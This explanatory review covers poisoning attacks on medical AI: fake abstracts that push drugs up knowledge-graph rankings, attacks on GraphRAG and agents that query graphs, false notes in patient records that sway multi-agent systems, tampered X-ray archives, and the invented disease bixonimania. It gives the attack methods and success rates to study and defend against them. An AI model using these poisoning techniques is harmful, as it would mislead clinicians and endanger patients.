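Researchers use these graphs mainly to look for links that no paper has reported. *A Literature-Based Knowledge Graph Embedding Method for Identifying Drug Repurposing Opportunities*, for example, describes a search of GNBR for existing drugs that might treat rare diseases that have no approved treatment.

One common way to score such candidates is DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) introduced for general databases of facts. It gives every drug, disease and relation an embedding, learned from the links in the graph. The score of a drug u for a disease v under the relation r is

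score(u, r, v) = u₁r₁v₁ + u₂r₂v₂ + … + u_d r_d v_d

where d is the length of the embeddings. Training adjusts the numbers until links in the graph score higher than links that are absent from it. To rank treatments for migraine, the software calculates the score of every drug with "treats" and "migraine" and sorts the results.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, "treats" is (1, 0.5) and migraine is (2, 2). Multiplying these two embeddings position by position gives (2, 1), so a drug's score is twice its first number plus its second. The other three drugs here are invented, like velmorax.

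| Drug | Embedding before | Score before | Embedding after the false link | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tersadol | (1.5, 1.0) | 4.0 | (1.5, 1.0) | 4.0 |
| Quendaril | (1.0, 1.2) | 3.2 | (1.0, 1.2) | 3.2 |
| Lumoprex | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 |
| Velmorax | (0.1, 0.8) | 1.0 | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 |

An attacker adds the link "velmorax treats migraine", and the software retrains. Training now has to raise velmorax's score for migraine. The quickest way is to move its embedding in the direction (2, 1), and a step of 0.7 times that is enough to take velmorax from last place to first. (In a real system the other embeddings would shift a little too.)

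Velmorax has hardly any genuine links. The embedding of a drug with hundreds would probably move much less, because each link also constrains it.

### One inserted link

Yang and colleagues began with this simple case, adding the false link directly to the graph without going through a paper. They scored the drugs with DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. The change raised the share of promoted drugs ranked in the top ten for their target disease from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share ranked first from 0.3% to 48.2%. ConvE was the least sensitive of the three methods, which the team attributes to its sharing most of its parameters across the whole graph.

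The jump is less surprising than it looks, because the ranking tested the same false link that had been added to the graph. More than a third of the drugs still missed the top ten, even though the graph now listed them as treatments for the disease.

The scoring formula treats a link from one abstract the same as a link from hundreds. GNBR also supplies a support score between 0 and 1 for each link, and the well-established link between metformin and type 2 diabetes scores 0.999 for treatment. Weighting links by these scores should reduce the influence of a lone false abstract, but it would also reduce the influence of a new drug's few genuine links.

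The team also tried to promote drugs for all diseases at once. It ranked drugs by PageRank, a formula that counts an entity as important if other important entities point to it. Drugs rose substantially in the ranking after one added link and kept rising with more, until the effect levelled off at about ten links. But PageRank measures a drug's prominence in the graph, so a high rank doesn't mean the drug is recommended for any particular disease.

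### One false abstract

An outsider can't usually write to the graph, so the false link has to come from a paper. To test how easily this works, Yang and colleagues took 2,000 drug–disease pairs that the graph did not connect and swapped each pair's names into a randomly chosen real abstract. They then ran four extraction methods, GNBR and three general-purpose ones. Every method extracted the false link for at least 30% of the pairs, and for at least 20% even after software had replaced 60% of the abstract's words to hide the copying. Text altered that heavily reads like nonsense, so the test shows that programs can extract links from sentences that make no sense, but a human screener would probably reject such an abstract.

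Scorpius was designed to produce readable text. It first chooses a link that should raise the drug's rank without looking out of place in the graph. The link doesn't have to join the drug directly to the disease, because a link between neighbouring entities can have the same effect. Language models then write an abstract that contains the link. The team added the abstract to the collection, rebuilt the graph and ranked the drugs again.

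For this test, the team paired each of the 80 drugs mentioned most often in Medline, the core of PubMed, with five random diseases. The 71.3% quoted above comes from these 400 pairs. It isn't comparable with the 64.3% from writing a link straight into the graph, because the samples differ and one figure counts a move from the top 1,000 while the other counts final positions. On the same 400 pairs, Scorpius did nearly as well as inserting the link directly, but it fell further behind when the aim was to promote a drug for all diseases.

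### Rare drugs, preprints and filters

The main test used the most frequently mentioned drugs, so it probably understated the risk to others. Yang and colleagues compared rare, medium and common drugs and found that the rare ones were easier to promote. They also simulated new drugs by deleting all of a drug's links before the attack, and these were more vulnerable too. The false link is then the drug's only link in the graph, so it alone determines the drug's embedding. Velmorax is only slightly less vulnerable than a drug with no links.

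Larger graphs were harder to poison. The team tested graphs of 20,000 to 60,000 entities, then merged in another database, PrimeKG, to reach 120,000 entities of ten types. The added variety also made poisoning harder, but Scorpius still raised drugs' rankings strongly in the largest graph when the filter for false links was lenient.

A graph built from a year of preprints on the server bioRxiv was easier to poison than one built from Medline. This held at every filter setting when the attack targeted one disease, and at the most lenient setting when it targeted all of them. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. That may be right, but they matched the two graphs by number of entities (15,142 each) and not by number of links. Medline covers decades of research, so its graph may simply have had more genuine links to hold each embedding in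 place. They also added the false abstracts to both collections without any review. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how often peer review would stop a false paper, which is the protection most people would expect from it. (Fraudulent papers do get through, as the retraction record shows.)

The filter scores how plausible each extracted link is and discards those below a threshold. At the low and medium settings, Scorpius still raised drugs' ranks substantially. The high setting weakened the attack, but it also removed many real links and made the graph's predictions worse. The 71.3% presumably comes from a lenient setting. As with the embedding detector, genuine new findings would probably be removed more often than other real links.

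Yang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to screen the abstracts instead of the links. Even at its strict setting, 78.2% of the false abstracts passed. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might catch more. But an abstract claiming that a drug helped with a disease it was never tested on may contain no internal errors. Without access to the trial data, a model can only judge whether the claim is likely.

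### How a ranking could reach a patient

Researchers usually use these rankings to choose which drugs to test, and doctors don't prescribe a drug on its ranking alone. Yang and colleagues mention that researchers used the platform Standigm ASK in drug discovery for a lung-scarring disease, and that the company MindRank used a biomedical graph to help find a drug candidate. Laboratory experiments would probably expose a useless candidate, but they would take time and money. The risk to patients is more direct when a disease has no approved treatment, because a doctor may then try an existing drug on weak evidence.

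The attack was also a simulation on the team's own copy of the data, so the results don't show whether a journal or preprint server would have accepted the abstracts, or whether a company's curators would have caught the links.

The results also don't show that experts would believe the abstracts. Yang and colleagues infer that people couldn't easily detect them partly from their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. But a fluent abstract can still make a claim that a migraine specialist would dismiss at once. Human evaluators had trouble telling Scorpius's abstracts from hand-written ones, but spotting machine writing is a different skill from judging a result. The small German study in which physicians judged false abstracts comes closer to testing whether experts would believe them. Their belief may hardly matter for a knowledge graph, since the extraction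 program could be the only thing that processes the abstracts.

### When a language model searches the graph

Scorpius did not test question answering, but language models now also search biomedical graphs. *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* (Soman, Rose and colleagues, 2024) uses one to build prompts. *MedKGent* (2025) presents a graph that accounts for confidence and change over time. Using this graph as a retrieval source raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on US medical exam questions from 59.9% to 68.3%.

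The first half of Scorpius carries over to such systems, because a false abstract can still add a link to the graph. The second half may be unnecessary if the model receives retrieved links as text, since a false link then only has to be retrieved and used in the answer, regardless of how DistMult would score it. Evidence on this is recent because, according to *RAG Safety* (2025), most earlier research on graph poisoning concerned embedding models.

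Much of the new work tests GraphRAG, in which a language model reads the whole corpus in advance, extracts entities and relations, and summarizes closely linked groups. The answering model then receives relevant parts of this graph, sometimes with the original passages. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the PoisonedRAG attack on about 300 medical questions that require combining two or more facts. The attack succeeded on 69.5% of them with ordinary RAG, 58.9% with Microsoft's GraphRAG and 56.8% with a lighter version, LightRAG. They count any wrong answer as a success in untargeted attacks, but only the attacker's chosen answer in targeted ones. If these figures use the untargeted definition, they include questions that the systems would have got wrong anyway.

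They offer two reasons for the lower rates. When the extracting model is given a true and a false statement together, it tends to write an accurate description. The search also favours relations attached to well-connected entities, and an isolated false statement creates poorly connected entities. Both protections depend on genuine text about the subject.

The same structure lets one falsehood spoil several answers. Suppose one doctor asks which medicines interact with velmorax and another asks whether liver disease changes its dose. Both answers may depend on which enzyme breaks the drug down, so a link to the wrong enzyme could corrupt both. Liang and colleagues built GRAGPoison, an attack that targets such shared relations, and it succeeded on up to 98% of questions in their tests.

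The attack did far worse when other researchers tested it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, compared it with PoisonedRAG and their own attack on a medical question set. KEPo presents the false claim as the latest development of a true fact, so that the graph links it to genuine entities. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that an answer supported the attacker's claim.

| System | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
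|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 72% | 70% | 71% |
| GraphRAG, searching group summaries | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| GraphRAG, searching single entities and links | 15% | 29% | 63% |
| LightRAG, broad search | 13% | 22% | 43% |
| LightRAG, narrow search | 15% | 30% | 57% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 21% | 21% | 40% |

A graph seems to protect against attacks designed for ordinary RAG, but the two studies differ widely on how much. Liang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by 11 points on GraphRAG, while Chen and colleagues found that it fell by 57 to 62 points. Different questions and definitions of success could account for much of that gap. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, also found that several earlier attacks damaged ordinary RAG much more than GraphRAG on non-medical questions.

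Protection against KEPo was much weaker. Changing the answering model made little difference, as the attack succeeded 57% to 60% of the time across four model families on LightRAG's narrow search. Rewording the user's question, telling the model to ignore instructions in documents, and scanning for suspicious phrases each lowered the success rate on GraphRAG by less than half a percentage point. Two of these defences target commands or odd text, but KEPo's documents are ordinary prose with a false ending.

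An attacker may not need to add a new document. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited words in existing texts before GraphRAG processed them. Their targeted attack changed 48 words out of 94,496 and produced the intended wrong answer in 93.1% of cases. A second attack changed 60 words out of 134,072 and cut accuracy from 95% to 50%, mainly by making references vaguer so that the software no longer recognised two mentions as the same thing. The corpora were a children's book and Wikipedia pages, so these results don't show that changing 48 words would work in a collection the size of PubMed. Medical texts would still give the second attack many opportunities, because most drugs have a brand name as well as a generic one. If the software failed to connect the two, a warning filed under velmorax's brand name would not appear in an answer about velmorax.

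Some AI agents query a graph database directly instead of reading text. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted false entries in a graph of computer code with 42 million entities and tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When asked directly about the false security claims, the models accepted them in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended questions, the rate was 3% to 55%. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false data when the researchers pasted it into the prompt, but always did when it came from a database query. A test that pastes false links into a prompt could therefore make a hospital's agent look safer than it is.

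Stricter system instructions had no effect on the models' trust. Letting the agent compare the graph with other sources cut that trust from 100% to between 0% and 25%, although this relies on the other sources being clean. (Graphs used to check finished answers also need clean data. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that one such checker became less accurate when researchers added random false links.) Read-only access prevented any changes to the graph through the agents' connection. A hospital should have that in place anyway, but it wouldn't stop a false abstract, because the program that turns papers into links needs write access.

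## False content in patient records and imaging reports

Many more people can write to a patient's record than to a biomedical knowledge graph. Doctors and nurses update the record daily, other hospitals send letters, and patients can often submit messages and documents. An AI assistant that answers from the record relies on what all of them write. A false statement in a patient's record competes for retrieval only with the rest of that record, which is far less text than the millions of abstracts in PubMed.

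### How an assistant searches a record

Suppose a doctor asks how much velmorax a new patient takes. A typical assistant first limits its search to that patient's record. Part of the record is fixed fields, such as medication orders, test results and allergies, which software can look up directly. The rest is free text, including admission notes, daily progress notes, letters and discharge summaries. The assistant splits this text into passages and searches them by embedding or keyword. It may favour recent notes, because last year's dose is often out of date. The model then answers from the fields and passages it receives.

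A patient record is a small corpus, which makes an attacker's task easier. If a record has a few hundred passages and only six mention velmorax, a false passage about the drug will probably be among the top five retrieved, even if the attacker makes no effort to match the question. The model's medical knowledge also gives less protection here, because its training data can't include the dose this patient took yesterday.

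False content can also come from sources other than staff. Referral letters bring in other hospitals' mistakes, which the receiving doctor may be unable to check. Patients fill in questionnaires and upload files through online portals, and someone who wants a particular prescription has a reason to invent a medical history. Automatic note-takers, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, can insert statements nobody made or omit parts of the conversation. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* describes plug-ins and middleware (software that passes data between systems) as further routes by which false content can reach a model without the user's knowledge.

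### How an honest mistake spreads

Clinicians often write a progress note by copying an earlier one and updating it. Suppose a doctor types "velmorax 40 mg" instead of "4 mg" in Monday's admission note, and colleagues copy the line into each note from Tuesday to Friday. The record then has five notes with the wrong dose and one medication order with the right one. If the assistant searches only the notes, all five passages it retrieves give 40 mg. If it also looks up the order, the model receives both doses, but the wrong one appears five times. In the TREC tests, GPT-4.1's answers mostly matched whichever position had more text supporting it.

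A model can't tell whether a wrong dose in a patient's record is a doctor's mistake or an attacker's insertion when the text is identical. Unlike a careless doctor, an attacker can choose the most harmful error and word it persuasively. But colleagues may copy a doctor's mistake into notes under their own names, which spreads it without any effort from an attacker. If the wrong dose appears in five notes, correcting one leaves four for the assistant to retrieve.

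GuardRAG and CleanBase, described earlier, look for planted documents that resemble one another. Copying makes genuine progress notes resemble one another too, so such a detector could flag much of a normal record. A more suitable approach might be to merge copied passages before the model reads them, so that a mistake copied five times counts as one statement, and to show the date of the original.

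### One invented detail in a case

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*, tested how models respond to a single false detail in a case description. They wrote 300 simulated cases, which physicians checked, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Six models produced 5,400 outputs under three settings: the default, a prompt designed to reduce invented content, and a temperature of 0, which makes output as predictable as possible.

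An output counted as a failure if the model elaborated on the invented detail. On average, the models failed in 66% of outputs by default and 44% with the cautionary prompt. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. The abstract gives a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", which presumably leaves out the cautionary prompt, since GPT-4o's 23% is below that range.

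These rates measure whether a model accepted a false detail, not whether it gave harmful advice. Some failures may be hard to avoid, because an unfamiliar test or drug name may be newer than the model's training data. A cautious model should say that it doesn't recognise the name rather than declare it false.

Newer models may not do better. Respan, a software vendor, describes a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 failed the same test 65% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 figure is second-hand and the model is no longer current, so this is weak evidence about today's best systems.

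### Discharge notes and social media posts

The same group published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, this time using real hospital text. As *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* explains, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes from MIMIC, a public database of anonymised hospital records. The researchers also used 140 false health claims from online forums and a set of simulated cases. They ran 20 models more than 3.4 million times. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models.)

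According to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, the models accepted the false content in 50,108 of 158,000 neutrally worded prompts, or 31.7%. The rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media claims. One false recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to soothe it with cold milk, when they might need emergency care. Several models treated this as ordinary advice.

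The 46.1% average is more worrying than it first appears because the prompt explicitly asked the models to identify false medical content, which a doctor requesting a summary of a discharge note would not do. However, the average includes some very small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted false content more than 45% of the time across all the material, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%.

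Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concludes in the Mount Sinai statement that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct, but the results don't quite establish that. The forum claims were common rumours, which people have probably debunked many times in the models' training data, while the physicians made up the discharge recommendations for the study. A single line in a long note may also be easier to miss than a short post. The simulated cases were clinical too but had a low acceptance rate, so clinical content alone can't explain the gap.

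That low rate contrasts with the 2025 study, in which models elaborated on false details in two thirds of simulated cases. The models and scoring differed, and the 2025 default setting didn't ask models to search for errors. Explicitly asking models to find errors may therefore help a lot with short cases but much less with a full discharge note.

The researchers also reworded the prompts to include ten kinds of faulty argument. Most of these made the models less likely to accept the false content or had no clear effect. An appeal to popularity lowered overall acceptance to 11.9%, perhaps because "everyone says so" is a common sign of a rumour. Appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments raised acceptance. The result for authority is consistent with the MedMisBench results on attributed sources.

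### A false note that every agent reads

Some experimental medical systems use several language-model agents, each with a clinical role, which discuss a case before deciding. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) found that when the record itself contains false text, a second agent doesn't reliably catch what the first one missed.

The researchers tested two multi-agent systems. MDAgents rates how complex a case is and assigns either one agent or a team, while the agents in MedAgents analyse the case, vote and revise a joint report until they agree. The cases were 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. For each one, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and added a passage supporting it to the end of the patient description. They adapted eight kinds of passage from earlier work and call them all prompt injection, but only two contain commands to the model.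 The other six are meant to persuade it, for example by citing an invented study or the agreement of a specialist team.

An attack counted as successful if it changed a correct answer to the attacker's chosen option. The table shows the average success rate over the eight kinds of passage. PromptArmor, the strongest existing defence overall, uses a language model to find and remove injected text.

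| System | No defence | PromptArmor | New defence | Accuracy without an attack, before and after the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9% → 90.5% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3% → 89.0% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4% → 90.0% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2% → 82.9% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4% → 81.2% |

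Discussion helped a little with Qwen, but with Llama, MDAgents did worse than a single model. A vote can correct an error only if the agents make different errors, and here they had all read the same false passage. In the Llama teams, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and almost two thirds with one.

Existing defences handled the commands well but often missed the persuasive notes. A note attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists succeeded in 31% of cases for MDAgents with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with the existing defence that worked best against it. In one example, such a note changed the system's advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive treatment to reassurance.

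### Checking judgments against the patient's findings

The title of the paper refers to a curious result. When a system had followed a false passage, the researchers asked the same model separately whether the patient's findings supported that passage. It rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases. The model had the knowledge to spot the problem but had not used it while answering the question. Sakib and colleagues built their defence on this, in four steps:

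1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as an observation (a symptom, examination result or test result) or an interpretation (a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction).
2. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model judges every interpretation against the observations and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
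4. The software deletes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again.

The first step keeps a false note from serving as evidence for itself. When the researchers removed that step, the specialist-team note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. The method should also work against copied errors, because copying an unsupported diagnosis adds no evidence for it.

On cases with no added text, the defence lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the extra processing cost about $2 per 1,000 records. It lowered accuracy more when the record contained a correct note that the model couldn't confirm. For MDAgents with Qwen, a true note raised accuracy on the exam questions from 89% to 98% without the defence, but only to 93% with it. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it, so about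 a third of the gain remained.

This is a serious drawback for velmorax. A kidney specialist's note that the patient must not exceed 4 mg is an interpretation, and a model with no information about velmorax can't confirm it from the test results. The defence might delete this note along with a false one recommending 40 mg. It is most likely to delete specialists' notes that contain something the reader doesn't already know, which is when those notes matter most. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checking model access to trusted clinical sources.

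The defence also treats every observation as true. If someone altered a kidney test to look normal, the defence would use the false result as evidence for a higher dose of velmorax. A copied line such as "takes velmorax 40 mg at home" could also pass, because it is worded as a fact about the patient, not a recommendation. The researchers say that such errors are outside the defence's scope and that hospitals must check for them where the data originate.

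The defence was less effective in harder tests. On MPIB, which puts false recommendations in retrieved documents, MDAgents with Qwen gave answers with a severity of at least 2 in 14.1% of cases with the defence, down from 26.5%, a much smaller reduction than on the exam questions. In another test, an attacker who saw each answer and could rewrite the passage up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. An employee with access to the assistant could make such repeated attempts, but someone who sends a hospital one forged letter could not.

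The patient descriptions came from exam questions and benchmarks, which are short and tidy. Real records contain many notes, some of which disagree for good clinical reasons. A diagnosis that looked right at first may have no support a few days later, and it isn't clear how well the defence would work on such records.

### Reports attached to X-rays

A system that interprets medical images can also search past cases. When a doctor submits a chest X-ray, the retriever compares the image's embedding with those of earlier X-rays and returns the closest match with its written report. The model uses that report to help interpret the new image. A false report in the archive can therefore affect anyone whose X-ray looks similar, whereas a false line in one patient's notes mainly endangers that patient.

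*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents M3Att, an attack on such archives. It can work without access to the doctor's image or question because chest X-rays look alike, so their embeddings form dense groups. For each of 40 groups, the attacker picks a suitable image and changes its pixels very slightly, which moves its embedding closer to the centre of the group and therefore to the embeddings of many future X-rays. In one example, this raised the share of test images with a planted image among their top five matches from 0.01% to 5%. The 40 planted pairs made up less than 1% of the archive.

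A language model then rewrites the attached reports, staying within ordinary clinical doubt. It might describe a finding as less severe, name a disease that looks similar, or lengthen the time until a follow-up scan. The researchers chose subtle changes because models often correct or reject blatant errors. Three simple filters, which looked for unusual images, unusual text and mismatched pairs, barely reduced how often the system retrieved the planted pairs.

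The table compares five question-answering and classification results and one report-writing result. IU-XRay and MIMIC are collections of chest X-rays with reports, CRC100k contains microscope images of bowel tissue, and LLaVA-Med is a model tuned for medical use. The retriever in the poisoned column is CLIP, a general image-and-text model. The last column covers only the cases in which the system retrieved a planted pair.

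| Model and task | No retrieval | Clean retrieval (average over retrievers) | Poisoned retrieval | Planted pair retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, IU-XRay true/false | 67.4% | 89.6% | 77.9% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o, IU-XRay multiple choice | 87.4% | 89.6% | 86.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5, MIMIC multiple choice | 74.7% | 81.2% | 70.3% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC true/false | 66.0% | 65.9% | 55.4% | 23.3% |
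| GPT-4o, CRC100k classification | 46.7% | 93.3% | 78.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, IU-XRay report consistency | 8.3% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 55.6% |

Except in the last row, these aren't ordinary accuracy figures. The researchers rescaled them so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100%:

score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

For true/false questions, where guessing gets half right, GPT-4o's scores of 67.36%, 89.64% and 77.88% in the first row correspond to about 84% correct without the archive, 95% with a clean archive and 89% with a poisoned one. Poisoning removed roughly half the benefit of retrieval.

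Across the five models, two retrievers and eleven measures in the full results, poisoned retrieval scored below no retrieval in only 12 of 110 comparisons, including the second, third and fourth rows of the table. In these cases clean retrieval had added little or nothing, so a smaller drop from poisoning was enough to push the score below that of no retrieval.

The average effects look mild largely because most questions still retrieved a genuine pair. When a question retrieved a planted pair, GPT-4o scored 61.5% on the true/false questions, below its score without retrieval, and did no better than guessing on the bowel tissue images. The cases in the last column are a subset, so the comparison with the other columns is rough. Report writing was affected less. GPT-4o's reports scored very poorly without an example to follow, and even a falsified example apparently helped.

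The comparison with clean retrieval is also uneven, because the clean scores average several retrievers while each poisoned score comes from one. On the IU-XRay true/false questions, Gemini 2.5 scored 76.1% with poisoned CLIP retrieval but averaged 72.6% with clean retrieval. Poisoning surely didn't improve its answers, and CLIP was probably a better retriever for that task than the others. Small differences between the clean and poisoned scores are therefore weak evidence of poisoning's effect.

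A poisoned archive can be unacceptable even if a model answers more accurately with it than with no archive. Without retrieval, a model makes errors in many directions, while M3Att's rewritten reports can push answers in chosen ones, such as towards treating an urgent finding as routine. Two systems with equal scores could therefore pose quite different risks to patients. M3Att is not targeted poisoning in the strict sense, since the test measured general accuracy and not whether a chosen question got a chosen answer.

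The effect of an earlier attack, MedThreatRAG, depended on the amount of poison. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated an archive that accepts outside contributions and added false reports, synthetic X-rays, and pairs in which the image and the report contradict each other. On IU-XRay questions, the accuracy of LLaVA-Med 1.5 was 75.5% without retrieval and 86.7% with a clean archive. A mixed attack at the 15% level lowered accuracy to 77.2%, still slightly above the result without retrieval. At the 35% level, accuracy fell to 71.2%, which was worse than using no retrieval. False text did more damage than false images at both levels.

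Zuo and colleagues describe 35% as a minimal amount of disturbance, but they don't make clear whether it refers to the share of false pairs in the archive. If it does, it is 35 times M3Att's 1%, and few outsiders could add that much to a hospital's archive unnoticed.

### Experiments and real hospitals

All this evidence comes from experiments, and none of these studies reports a case in which someone falsified a real hospital's records or images to mislead an AI system. The 2026 discharge notes came from real patients, but physicians inserted the false recommendations for the test. Sakib and colleagues used no real patient records, and both image studies used public collections.

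A real attack could be hard to recognise. If a patient receives 40 mg of velmorax because of a wrong line in the admission note, investigators will probably suspect a typing error first, and they'll usually be right. The edit history may show who typed the line but not why. Zuo and colleagues recommend signed logs of where each item in an archive came from and a quick way to restore an earlier version. Similar logs for patient notes would also help with honest mistakes, because staff who found the wrong dose in Friday's note could trace it back to Monday and correct every copy.

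## An invented disease on the open web

General chatbots search the open web, where anyone can publish, whereas a hospital controls who can write to its records. In spring 2024 a team led by the Gothenburg researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly gave the eyelids a pink tint, and published false accounts of it. Within about a month, chatbots were describing it as real. Unlike the laboratory attacks, this one reached products the public was using, but nobody recorded the conditions as carefully.

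### From a blog post to a journal

The name "bixonimania" first appeared in mid-March 2024 on the blogging site Medium. Two preprints followed on the server Preprints.org, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) on 26 April and *Bixonimania* (2024) on 6 May. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a language model's answers. She had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out.

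The team left plenty of signs that the papers were fake. "Mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye specialist would use for a skin condition. The lead author's name roughly means "the lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The first paper thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and its results section states that the entire paper is made up. The second describes its participants as "made-up individuals". Readers with some background knowledge could also notice that both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red, and that the second reports results for skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

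A person who read either paper in full would notice that the work is fictional, but a search system might pass only part of it to the model. Neither abstract includes the disclosure. According to the first, the disease affects about 1 in 90,000 people and software can detect it with 92% accuracy. If a system retrieves only that passage, the model receives what looks like an ordinary study summary, without the disclosure that appears elsewhere in the paper. The second preprint also lists three supposed earlier papers with "bixonimania" in their titles, so it appears to belong to an established literature.

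*AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (Kumar, 2026) reports that by 13 April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". That same month, Google's Gemini blamed the condition on too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of the questions named the disease, while others only mentioned discoloured eyelids and blue light. The search engine Perplexity repeated the figure of one in 90,000, according to ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026).

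In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. None of the study's measurements concerned the invented disease, but one sentence of its discussion calls bixonimania an emerging form of periorbital melanosis, linked to blue light, and cites the second preprint.

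Cureus retracted the article at the end of March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it, after the journal Nature asked about it. According to Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the retraction notice identifies three irrelevant references in the article, one of them to a fictitious disease. Nature published Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the experiment on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, which it had posted 23 months earlier, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the first preprint.

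### Live search or training data

Osmanovic Thunström built the experiment around training data. She describes Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's large archive of web pages, as the main source for building language models. ThePrint also presents the archive as the disease's route to the chatbots. But a chatbot that searches the web can repeat claims from a new page the day a search engine indexes it, without any change to the model.

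The dates make training an unlikely explanation for the earliest answers. Kumar dates the fake paper to 15 March 2024, but the team didn't submit the first preprint until 15 April, two days after Copilot's answer. Only the blog posts were online when Copilot answered, and they were about four weeks old. Developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so four weeks is too short for a blog post to pass through an archive, a training run and testing.

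Copilot's answer may not have come from any document. It contains no fact about the disease beyond its rarity, and its wording, "Bixonimania is indeed", reads like agreement with a user who had already named it. Omar and colleagues found that models often elaborate on invented medical terms in their prompts. An answer that includes the name when the user hasn't mentioned it is much stronger evidence that the model drew on a document, because no model could guess the word "bixonimania" from a description of pink eyelids.

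The table gives the more likely route for each documented answer.

| Answer | Date | More likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot: a rare condition | 13 April 2024 | Live search of the blog posts, or a guess | It came before both preprints and contains no specific detail |
| Gemini: caused by blue light | April 2024 | Live search, or a repeat of the question | The name doesn't suggest this cause, but the user may have mentioned it |
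| Perplexity: one in 90,000 | April 2024 | Live search | The number is too specific to guess and matches the first preprint |
| ChatGPT: advice on whether symptoms fit | April 2024 | Probably live search, if the user did not name the disease | The posts were too recent for training |
| One or more chatbots: a proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis | March 2026 | Either | Two years is long enough for training, and the pages were still online |
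| ChatGPT: probably made up, then real a few days later | March 2026 | Unclear | Different search results or ordinary random variation could explain the change |
| Several chatbots: a fictional disease | April 2026 | Live search | The change followed Nature's report within two weeks |

ThePrint dates the chatbots' answers to mid-April, but the preprint containing Perplexity's figure went online on 26 April. Either Perplexity's answer came after that date or the figure was already in a blog post. The second explanation is plausible because the first post's title was a question about how many people suffer from bixonimania.

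The answer about "periorbital melanosis" uses Banchhor and colleagues' term, whereas both preprints use "hyperpigmentation". The chatbot may therefore have drawn on their article, or on something that quoted it. But the two terms are near-synonyms, so a model could also have swapped one for the other.

The corrections of April 2026 are some of the best evidence that the chatbots used live search. Kumar writes that many commercial models "immediately updated their database" after Nature's report. Retraining a model takes much longer, so it is more likely that the chatbots searched for the word and now found news articles about a hoax. A developer could also have added a rule for this one term, which would look the same to a user.

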